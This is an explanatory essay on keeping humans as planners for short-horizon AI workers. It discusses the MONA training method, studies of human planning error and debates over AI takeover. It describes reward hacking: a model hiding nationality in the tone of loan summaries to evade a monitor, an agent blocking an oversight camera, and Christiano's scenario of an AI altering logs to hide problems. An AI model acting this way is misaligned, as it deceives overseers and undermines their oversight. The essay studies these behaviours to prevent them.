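# The costs of keeping humans as planners for short-horizon AI workers

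## How the arrangement works and why it is proposed

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as editing files, running code or sending messages. AI safety researchers disagree about how much long-range planning these agents should do. One proposal leaves that planning to people. A person breaks a large goal into bounded subgoals, each with its own finishing condition, and gives them to the AI one at a time. The AI stops after completing each subgoal, and a person must decide what happens next. Supporters hope to get most of the work a capable AI could do, without having to train it or trust it to pursue long-term goals.

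Suppose a developer at an online shop wants customers to be able to download their order history as a spreadsheet. The developer's first subgoal is a database query that returns every order one customer has placed. The developer names the table that holds the orders and specifies that the task is finished when the query returns the right rows for three test customers. The AI writes the query, runs the tests, which all pass, and stops. While checking the work, the developer looks up a regular customer who wasn't in the tests and finds half of that person's orders missing, because the shop's system treats an old and a new email address as two people. The developer had planned to build the spreadsheet file next, but postpones that and makes the next subgoal a way of joining split accounts.

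The planning loop consists of choosing a subgoal, specifying it, carrying it out, checking the result and choosing again. In each round, the AI's work takes machine time (m), and the person's choosing, specifying and checking take attention time (h). Waiting time (w) is the gap between the AI finishing and someone turning to its work, such as when the developer is in a meeting. Subgoal size (L) is the amount of work the AI does between one human decision and the next. The developer could have chosen a larger subgoal by asking for the query, the file and the download button together, but would then have found the split accounts later or missed them.

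People already work in roughly this way with coding agents. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use these agents. One wrote a long prompt, then told the agent to "do just step 1". For *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company, had a model classify about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt. The sample leaves out agents that run without a person at the keyboard, so it probably overstates the human share of planning across all agent use.

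### What a short horizon means

Writers on AI use the word "horizon" for several quantities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, uses it for the difficulty of a task, measured by how long the task would take a human. This differs from how long the AI runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) pointed out that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model since overtaken, an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, while the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. In the safety argument, "horizon" instead means the time until the results that an AI's training rewards, or that the AI otherwise works toward.

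A short-horizon worker, which technical papers call myopic, is an AI system trained or deployed to complete its current subgoal and not to pursue results beyond it. The restriction applies only to what the worker aims for, so it may still be very capable, and its subgoal may be one that would take a skilled person a day.

### Choosing, approving and reviewing

People use "human planning" and "human oversight" loosely for three different jobs, and the arrangement depends on one of them in particular.

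The developer at the online shop chooses the subgoals, and the AI acts only when the developer gives it a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, and at the lowest level the user is an operator. A later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), describes the operator as "in charge of long-term planning", with the agent giving support on demand.

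When a person approves a plan instead of writing it, the AI drafts the steps and the person accepts, edits or rejects them. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which presents an agent built around such joint planning, expects users' edits to add knowledge the agent lacks and, in some fields, better planning ability. It also expects that users who have seen the plan can watch its execution less closely. But a person editing a draft starts from the options the AI included. A draft for the spreadsheet feature might list the query, the file and the button, and a developer could approve all of it without thinking of customers with two addresses.

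A reviewer of finished work comes in even later and can send the product back, but by then someone or something else has already decided what to build.

In practice one person often does more than one of these jobs. Of the 13 developers Huang and colleagues observed, 11 were designing something new. Eight of those 11 wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one had the agent polish a plan the developer had already written. Nine of the 13, all working in fields they knew, also reviewed every change the agent made. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that oversight began before the agent had done anything. The developers configured agents in advance, planned jointly with them, monitored them live and reviewed the results. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company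 and all used agents at least weekly, so the interviews show what experienced users do but give little indication of how common these practices are.

### The safety argument

The case for short horizons starts from how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward whatever earned more. When the reward adds up over a long chain of actions, training can strengthen an early action solely because it led to reward many steps later, even if nobody understands why it did. Designers seldom write a reward that matches exactly what they want, so some of that reward comes from reward hacking, behaviour that scores well but that the designers would reject if they understood it. Over a long chain, a system can learn hacks whose separate steps all look innocent. If training counts only the immediate reward for each action, the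 reward a hack earns later does not strengthen its first step.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this reasoning into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent at step i learns to pick the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

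where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With MONA the agent learns to maximize only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. All the foresight that training supplies enters through rᴬ, and the overseer has to give it on the strength of how useful the action seems, without seeing how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under these rules has no incentive to influence later states or later rewards. It keeps an incentive to impress the overseer now.

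They built three small test environments where a multi-step hack was possible, and gave both training methods the same rewards in each. Two of the environments had two steps and used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The model given ordinary training wrote correct but trivially easy tests, then wrote code that passed them but did badly on good held-out tests. The MONA-trained model scored lower than the ordinarily trained one on its own tests but higher on the held-out tests.

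The other language-model task concerned loan applications. The model summarized an application while a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded this limit and scored very high, while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing an English applicant in more doubtful terms than a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA-trained model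 scored roughly 0.4, and swapping nationalities did not affect its performance.

The loan task also showed why the overseer must not base approval on outcomes. In one variant, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and computed approval by scoring its final decision. Hacking returned, even though the agent still optimized a single step.

The remaining environment was a grid game in which an agent earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera is supposed to end the game after the first box. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with a box and then score twice, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and finished. Because the game has many steps, the researchers could also test horizons between these two, and they found that longer horizons made the hack more common. When they added noise to the overseer's approvals, the agent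 needed a longer horizon to do the task well, although some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. Poor foresight in the overseer thus creates pressure to lengthen the horizon, which makes hacking more likely.

MONA reduced the measured reward by up to 0.6 points out of a possible 1.0 in the loan task, and by about one point out of two on the grid. In all three environments, however, the lost reward would have come from a hack, so it was not worth having. The more important loss is of good strategies that people can't understand, but these experiments contained none. Farquhar and colleagues expect that loss to be real. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and later judged it brilliant, and an overseer approving one move at a time would probably not have rewarded it. Farquhar and colleagues advised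 against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still catch and patch. They also proved a limit on how much performance MONA can lose: if the approvals match the results an expert would expect to get from each position, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

The protection does not cover hacks that fit inside one step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. Removing an incentive also does not guarantee that the model will behave well, since it may have goals from other parts of its training or find a hack by accident.

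Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid. In the original team's released data, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with hacking in 0.0% and intended behaviour in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original runs, not a repeat of the full training. Heath's new experiments replaced the ideal overseer, whose approvals came from a solved version of the game, with simple statistical models that learned to predict whether a move led toward the intended behaviour or toward the hack. In the best run, hacking stayed at zero but intended behaviour fell to 11.9%. Heath attributes the drop to too little training, which is plausible because the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Most settings also had only one run. The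 absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that hardly ever completes the task has few chances to cheat at it.

### From training to deployment

MONA is a way of training an AI, whereas keeping humans as planners is a way of deploying one, so a company can do either without the other. It could give a model trained over long horizons one subgoal at a time, though the model would still have whatever it learned in training. It could also train a model with MONA and then let it run alone for hours. Both approaches rely on a person's judgement to decide which steps serve the distant goal. A company that uses both can undo the benefit by accident if it retrains its AI workers on records of which finished projects succeeded, because earlier steps are then rewarded for the project's eventual outcome again.

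The overseer in MONA does not have to invent the steps, so the role is closer to approving an AI's proposals than to choosing subgoals. Farquhar and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task personally. They expected a looser rule to be right more often, because people can judge plans they could not have produced.

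Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, makes a general argument from the same point in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but does not know how. An AI proposes a plan, then further steps as circumstances change, and its only objective is the reward it gets for each proposal. If the person can recognize good next steps, the AI's best way to earn reward may be to propose steps that actually lead to the billion. The person would then get superhuman help toward a year-long goal from an AI whose own objective extends only to the next rating. The argument assumes that the AI cannot seize control of the rating process and that the person can tell which plans are legal and ethical.

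Carlsmith lists four grounds for continued pessimism and calls them all fair. The tasks that matter most for safety may be too hard for people even to check; the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of steerable nanotechnology. Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-horizon system into a long-horizon one. And the method may lose out to rivals who train AIs on long-term goals, which Carlsmith thinks people may well do. The difficulty of checking is somewhat less worrying because an AI that only persuades its overseer to reward bad plans will produce plans that look good and fail, which is a milder outcome than plans optimized for an AI takeover.

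MONA bears only partly on the worry about goals, and not on the worry about rivals. That worry depends on how much slower or worse the work gets when humans plan it, and much of that can be measured. A person's plan may be weaker than a machine's, though how often is disputed. Information also gets lost between subgoals. A worker that sees only the database query isn't told that customers want the spreadsheet for their tax returns, so it can't point out that the spreadsheet has no column for tax. The finished query then has to wait for the developer to come back, and if ten workers finish at once, the developer has to divide limited attention among them. The developer may also check a faulty result and pass it. Larger subgoals would mean fewer waits, but each result would contain more for the developer to miss.

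## How human planning errors cap what the system can achieve

If the developer at the online shop had never looked up that regular customer, customers with two email addresses would have downloaded only half their order history, even if the AI had carried out every later step perfectly. This is the planning ceiling, the limit that the quality of the human's plan places on the result, however well the AI carries out each step.

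A small model puts numbers on it. A plan has n steps. With probability p the plan is sound, meaning that completing every step would reach the goal, and the worker completes each step with probability q. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is

p × qⁿ

If a ten-step plan has a 70% chance of being sound and a worker completes each step 90% of the time, the worker completes all ten 35% of the time and the project succeeds 24% of the time. Raising the worker's per-step success rate to 99% lifts project success to 63%, and 99.9% lifts it to 69%. No improvement in the worker can lift project success above 70%, the chance that the plan is sound.

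Good planning also matters more when workers are better. Improving the planner from p = 0.7 to p = 0.9 adds seven percentage points at q = 0.90 and 18 at q = 0.99. Bad plans account for about two-fifths of all failures with the weaker worker and about four-fifths with the stronger one.

### Lucky plans and second attempts

The formula assumes that a bad plan always fails and that nobody replans. In practice, some bad plans work by luck. The developer's first plan would have worked for a shop where every customer had one email address. If a bad plan still reaches the goal with probability b when the worker completes every step, the ceiling rises from p to p + (1 − p)b. With b = 0.2, it rises from 70% to 76%.

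Replanning can raise the ceiling further. Suppose the person notices a bad plan with probability d and replaces it once, with a new plan that is also sound with probability p. The ceiling becomes p + (1 − p)dp. When p is 0.7, that is about 80% if the person notices half of the bad plans and 91% if they notice all of them. These figures are generous, because someone who overlooked a problem once may well overlook it again, and because noticing a bad plan depends on how well people check finished work, which is subject to other kinds of error.

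Retrying a failed step raises the worker's success rate, q, but doesn't fix a wrong plan. One retry after every failure raises q from 0.90 to 0.99, because both attempts fail only once in a hundred times.

The planning loop includes replanning, as when the developer postponed the spreadsheet file to deal with the split accounts. The strict formula fits better when a person approves all ten steps in advance and doesn't return to revise them.

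People seem to trade off how far ahead they plan against how often they replan. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (2015), players touched disks that scrolled down a screen, choosing between two neighbouring disks at each step, and larger disks scored more. The players behaved as if they had limited capacity for thought, either planning less deeply to recalculate more often, or the reverse. Someone planning for an AI might likewise get by with short plans if the worker stops often enough for a new one. Each stop takes the planner's time and attention, and may leave the worker waiting.

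### Where human plans go wrong

Optimistic time estimates are the best-known planning error. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), students predicted that they would finish their honours theses in about 34 days on average, but they took about 55. When a goal has a deadline, this kind of error can ruin a plan even if every subgoal is correct, because the planner commits to more subgoals than there is time for.

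The evidence that people search too few steps ahead is more mixed. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) gave people puzzles on their phones. Players had 60 seconds to trace a path through all the "gems" on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always heading for the nearest gem, but in others this led to a dead end, and players had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The 65 people who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles solved a smaller share of those that required planning further ahead.

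Eluchans and colleagues then compared each player's path before the first backtrack with the paths of eight computer planners, which looked between one and eight gems ahead. At every level of difficulty, the best match was the planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles required. So the players adjusted how far ahead they planned to suit the problem, instead of always searching to the same shallow depth. However, the players could see the whole grid from the start, which may have helped them judge how far ahead they needed to plan, while the developer at the online shop had no such view of the accounts.

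People also plan imperfectly in other tasks. *Approximate planning in spatial search* (2024) summarizes work on the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people stack disks in a given order using as few moves as possible. People stray further from the best solution when it requires deeper planning. Expertise helps, but only to a point. Classic studies that Eluchans and colleagues cite found that top chess players look between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, although another study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8.

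People also reject some plans before evaluating them fully. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which participants planned sequences of two to eight moves, each with a known gain or loss. With eight moves, there were 256 possible sequences. Participants tended to stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss, even though later gains might have made up for it. A developer who planned this way might never seriously consider a plan that begins with a painful database migration.

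The way people divide a task into subgoals also reflects the effort of planning. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone walking from work to the post office who has rarely made that trip. It may be easier to head first for a familiar café along the way, even if a slightly shorter route exists. In their model, a person values a subgoal by

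−(steps in the path) − (time spent planning it)

and chooses the set of subgoals that gives the best total over all the trips the person might need to make.

Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people, who learned to navigate small networks of eight linked locations and then said which location they would use as a subgoal for various trips. The model predicted their answers better than two rival accounts of what good subgoals are for, but a simple rule of thumb, picking locations that lie on many shortest paths, predicted them better still. The researchers regard this as a sensible use of limited thought. People who chose subgoals more often took shorter paths, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). *Learning to Decompose* (2025) reports similar preferences in neural networks that had learned to navigate the same kind of environment, so replacing the human with a machine would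 not necessarily remove them.

The trade-off changes when an AI carries out the plan. Extra steps matter less and the person's thinking becomes the scarce resource, so a roundabout plan that is easy to think of may be the right choice. But the person may split the task at points that are familiar to a human, into pieces that don't match what the AI does well. The experiment could not detect this, because its participants carried out their own plans.

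All of these laboratory tasks had clear rules, and most took seconds or minutes. They show plausible ways for p to fall below 1, but we can't use them to estimate p for a software project, let alone for a strategy that runs over months or years.

### Letting people edit an AI's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how plans changed when people helped make them. The study used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old. The agent drafted a numbered plan for an everyday task, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated environment.

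The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 248 people from an online crowdsourcing platform split into four groups of 60 to 64. Participants either edited the draft, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, or had to accept it as it was. They also either supervised the execution, approving or correcting each action, or accepted whatever the agent did. Everyone did the same six tasks. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning it covered the whole request with every necessary detail. In the table, the two figures for edited plans come from the group that only edited and the group that also supervised. The last four columns give the percentage of correct final results.

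| Task | Draft plan | Edited plan | No involvement | Supervised only | Edited only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarm setting | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
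| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Participants' edits made the plans slightly worse on average. They improved the currency plan but significantly worsened four others, including all three that had started with full marks. This average depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because half of the drafts already had full marks and editing could not improve them. With worse drafts, the same participants might have raised the average.

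The currency task shows most clearly how planning errors limit results. The task was to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the draft plan put both transactions under one main step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it made the first transaction and skipped the second. Nobody who had to accept the draft got a correct result, even when they supervised the execution, because supervisors could not add a step. Editors could fix the plan by splitting the step in two, but only about one in eight of them got both transactions done, even though the tutorial had explained that each main step becomes one action.

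The reverse happened with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Supervisors who noticed could correct it, and they succeeded about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for everyone else. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement had a statistically significant effect on how often the final result was correct.

People left bad plans alone because they trusted them too much. In the two groups that could not edit, only 3% to 21% of participants distrusted any given flawed plan, and one participant who could edit wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People may have damaged good plans by removing details that looked superfluous to them but that the agent needed. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed.

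Involvement was also tiring. Participants who edited plans reported significantly different levels of mental demand, time pressure and frustration from those who did not, and were less confident in their plans. Those who both edited and supervised had the heaviest load. They also took longer, and the researchers paid them for 40 minutes instead of the planned 30.

Bad plans did not always fail. Execution succeeded 1.8% of the time when the plan was missing a piece (a score of 1 or 2), 59% when a detail was wrong or absent (3 or 4), and 66.7% when the plan was good (5). The small gap between the last two figures probably understates how much details matter, because the trip to Japan lowered the success rate for good plans by failing for reasons other than its plan.

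The experiment enforced the other assumption, that nobody replans. Participants could not return to the plan once execution had begun, even if they saw that the agent was about to skip a transaction. One participant suggested testing and revising the plan in rounds, which is close to what the planning loop allows. The participants were also new to the agent, and they corrected its draft instead of choosing subgoals themselves. The study therefore gives good reason not to assume that human involvement improves a plan, but it is weak evidence about experienced people who plan their own work.

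### A human in the planner's seat

Two robot studies come closer to the arrangement, because in both a person chose each command and a machine carried it out. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that does household chores. Given a request such as "clean the bedroom" and images from the robot's cameras, the model first names a subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". It then works out the movements from the images and the subtask alone, so the researchers could replace the planner and keep the low-level controller the same.

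One study compared several planners on four chores: putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. The rooms were new to the robot, and it earned points for each part of a chore it completed. One planner was an expert human, included to show the best score anyone could expect. The model's own planner scored higher than the expert. GPT-4, which had to choose from a list of common subtasks and had no training on robot data, scored lowest.

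The winning planner had learned partly from experts who talked the robot through chores one subtask at a time. These sessions made up only about 11% of the examples of high-level planning for mobile robots, but a version trained without them did significantly worse. The experts had been directing a trained low-level controller, so their commands reflected what such a controller could do as well as how to tidy a room. A person can know that the pillow comes next and still do worse than a planner that better judges which command, at which moment, will get the pillow onto the bed.

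In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a human planner, who solved nearly every task when every kind of command was available. They had trained a robot arm's controller to accept whole tasks, subtasks, simple motions ("move left"), points in the camera image, paths for the gripper to follow, and mixtures of these. The person watched the arm and could change the command whenever at least two seconds had passed since the last change.

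The researchers then restricted the person to one kind of command at a time. Success fell, although each of the more detailed kinds still worked better than naming the whole task. Simple motions worked best overall. Points and paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, since a controller that doesn't recognize the word for an object can still close its gripper at a marked spot. Subtasks, the kind of command that the π0.5 planner produces, were not the best in any category of task.

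A machine planner also benefited from the wider choice of commands. On a separate set of longer tasks, Google's Gemini 3.0 completed 64% of the required steps on average when it could give only subtasks, and 84% when it could also use motions, points and mixtures. In one of the restricted runs, Gemini commanded the arm to grasp a screw, but it picked up a toy corn cob. Gemini detected the mistake and had the arm release the corn, but could then only repeat "grasp the screw". The arm took the corn again, and later a mushroom. Chen and colleagues think a command to move up and left would probably have worked.

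The difference between the two studies could come from the planner or from the commands. The second study gives strong evidence that commands matter, because the controller stayed the same and success changed with the commands the person could use. But a narrow set of commands can't fully explain why the expert lost in the first study, because the learned planner also worked through subtasks and must have chosen or timed them better. The studies also used different robots and tasks, and neither compared a human with a learned planner while giving both the full range of commands. Without that comparison, the π0.5 result is poor evidence that people are bad at deciding what a robot should do next.

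These results also show a weakness in the formula p × qⁿ, which treats the planner and the worker as separate. A person may choose the right subgoal but phrase it in a way the worker handles badly, which lowers q even though the plan is sound. Part of the apparent limit on planning may therefore be a communication problem, which practice with a particular worker or a wider choice of commands could reduce. Coding agents already accept instructions at any level of detail, from "add a download button" to the exact line to change, so their users are less likely to get stuck as Gemini did with the screw. But users still have to know when detail is needed, and giving it takes time. The person who solved nearly every task with the robot arm was watching one arm continuously and could step in every two seconds.

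## Whether a machine would choose better long-range goals

Keeping a human planner who is right 70% of the time hurts a project only if another available planner would do better. In the ten-step project with the stronger worker, a planner who was right 90% of the time added 18 percentage points. A machine that was right 72% of the time would add less than two, and one that was right 60% of the time would subtract nine. We can't determine from controlled tests of human plans on short tasks which of these machines we have when the goal is a year or more away.

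### The case that the loss is small

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argued that people would lose little by keeping long-range decisions for themselves. They were responding to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own will take control from humanity. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Because the human executive can already use AI's superhuman short-term skills, the all-AI firm wins only if its strategy is also much better. Barak and Edelman accepted that future AI would process information far better than people do, but doubted that this would give it much advantage in leading a firm.

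Their main premise is that the world becomes unpredictable beyond some time horizon, which they illustrate with a cartoon graph. As the horizon lengthens, predictions become less reliable, and making the best possible prediction takes more skill and data. Beyond a certain point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to use. Their model case is weather, where heavy computation improves forecasts for days to weeks ahead, but beyond that the long-run average does about as well. The cartoon isn't based on data, so we can't use it to determine whether a business would reach that point at six months or at twenty years.

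The advantage of greater skill could shrink quickly at longer horizons because small errors compound. Suppose a small error in a planner's picture of the market doubles every month. A rival whose picture is a thousand times more accurate can see only about ten months further, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. To see another ten months ahead, the rival needs a picture a million times more accurate than the first planner's. Barak and Edelman claimed that economies share chaotic systems' sensitivity to small initial differences, not that they meet the formal definition of chaos.

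They also thought long-range strategy would be hard to train. If a system is rewarded only at the end of a long chain of actions, and each action might lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. With a 5% risk at each step, 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. Chess programs got around this by replaying positions millions of times, which a company can't do with a product launch.

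Human leaders could use much of what an AI adviser knows. An adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a person can follow that reasoning and track the market share. An AI executive would add something only if its strategy could not be explained this way, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of possible replies can justify. The board would have to follow such a strategy blindly for years. Barak and Edelman saw little evidence that such strategies pay off in a noisy world and doubted that sensible boards would accept them, though commercial pressure may push boards to do so.

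The evidence about people comes from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. The argument is that if raw information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

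Their argument covers less of the planning loop than it first seems to. They count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as short-term goals, and they expect AI to do very well at them. "Long-term" in the essay means a company's strategy for a decade or a country's for a generation. The developer at the online shop, deciding whether to fix split accounts before building the spreadsheet file, is choosing subgoals on a scale of days. The cartoon gives no reason to expect that person to keep an advantage over AI. Even if the essay is right, it supports keeping people in charge of the company's long-term direction but doesn't settle whether they should also choose next week's tasks.

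### Replies to the essay

In a comment under the essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, agreed that AI's comparative advantage would probably lie in short, well-scoped decisions and that people could stay competitive for longer on big-picture questions. But Christiano thought the Swedish scores were close to worthless as evidence. Executives are quite clever, but they also need experience and other abilities that a test barely measures, and firms choose them imperfectly. Both factors would lower their average score even if intelligence helped a great deal. Edelman, in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, conceded that this might be the weakest point in the article.

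Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, disputed the main premise. Kosoy argued that chaos erases information about the starting point when a system moves within fixed bounds, as weather does. But wealth and technology have grown for a very long time and are far from their bounds, so a planner who accumulates them can gain a lasting advantage. Barak, in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, answered that such trends are predictable, but that a fairly simple rule captures them best and anything more intricate becomes noise. Kosoy replied that slow and fast processes run side by side, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what to do now.

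Barak and Kosoy both have a point. A shop's owner can't foresee the day, five years from now, when its server will fail, but can foresee that the business will outgrow it. That is useful long-range planning, and it doesn't require exceptional intelligence. Barak and Kosoy disagree about how many slow processes only a superhuman planner would notice or know how to exploit, and neither had a measurement of that.

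Christiano's main objection would stand even if long-range skill were worth nothing. Barak and Edelman assumed that AI systems would get long-term goals because somebody wanted their long-term planning, but Christiano described how training on short tasks could also produce such goals. A company could judge its coding AI by reading the code and the AI's explanation of it, but running the code and seeing what users report is a better test, especially once the AI knows more than its reviewers. Training on those results also rewards the AI for hiding problems, for example by altering logs. If the company discovers the tampering weeks later and trains against it, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid whatever somebody would eventually discover, which is a long-term goal. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem under the training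 methods of the time. So a firm might keep its human executive, lose no strategic ability, and still end up with AI workers that have long-term goals.

Sam Marks, another commenter, questioned whether planning is a long-term task. Marks argued that writing a plan for long-term profit is a bounded task, and that a developer could train a model to do it using human-written plans labelled by quality. The training would not need rewards based on years of business results. Edelman objected at first that a plan's success depends on long-term results. After Marks explained that the training would use only predicted consequences, Edelman called it a possible middle ground, though still closer to a long-term agent. Christiano, like Marks, thought that most strategic planning is ordinary short reasoning about the distant future, though forming new concepts or coming to understand a field deeply might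 be exceptions.

If Marks is right, the difficulty of training over long horizons protects human planners much less than the essay suggests. It still protects them somewhat, because imitating human plans gets a model to about the level of a good human planner but does not obviously take it further. The person would then be judging a machine's plans, as in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example, and that is closer to approving plans than to making them.

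### Human-and-engine teams in chess

Chess has the longest record of people choosing moves with a machine's help. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone during the 1990s and 2000s. Kasparov's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs won it with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Their skill was closer to planning than to playing chess, because it lay in knowing which positions to have the engines examine and which engine's analysis to trust.

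That advantage has since disappeared. Barak and Edelman knew of no major tournament for such teams after AlphaZero, the self-taught program that DeepMind unveiled in 2017, and presumed that the human players would have been unnecessary. The absence of tournaments is indirect evidence, but correspondence chess supports the same conclusion. Its players may consult engines and have days for each move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so a person can add very little.

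In chess, people kept a useful role for perhaps ten or fifteen years after a machine first beat the best of them, and then lost it. That is a reason to doubt that human direction will stay valuable just because it is valuable today. But chess has no hidden information and no chance, its rules never change, and a program can play the same position any number of times. Barak and Edelman's argument implies that machines will win under those conditions. Chess therefore shows that a human planner's contribution can vanish once the machine plans better, but not whether a machine will plan better in a market or a laboratory.

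### Forecasting

Forecasting tests their premise more directly because it measures how much skill helps in the real world. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular tournament in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots give probabilities for the same events. Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots and combines each team's predictions, usually by taking the median. The spring 2026 questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

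*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, is the latest comparison of the professionals with the bot team. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The bot team had trailed by 11.3 and 8.9 points in the last two quarters of 2024, 17.7 and 20.0 in the first two of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026. Because the scores compare logarithms of probabilities, a 20-point gap on a yes-or-no question means that one side typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened. A 0.26-point gap means about a quarter of one percent more.

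A flat result like this could mean that both teams have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, as the cartoon suggests, or that the bots are improving and were measured while overtaking the other team. The team scores alone aren't enough to tell which. The change from spring to summer was not statistically significant, and the summer p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the bots might have been clearly ahead or clearly behind.

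Other results suggest that bots may overtake the best human forecasters. When forecasters were ranked individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but Wilson found that only four did in summer. Individual rankings are noisy, but they would not have changed this way if everyone had already reached a limit. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was in first place in late August in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AI systems finished in the top two places in September, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close.

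Skill also still affects scores on these questions. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while the ten best bots matched them. If the events had been too unpredictable for skill to matter, the weaker bots would not have lowered the team's score so much. The best achievable score could still be only slightly above the professionals', but the gap means that the forecasters were not all using the same rule of thumb.

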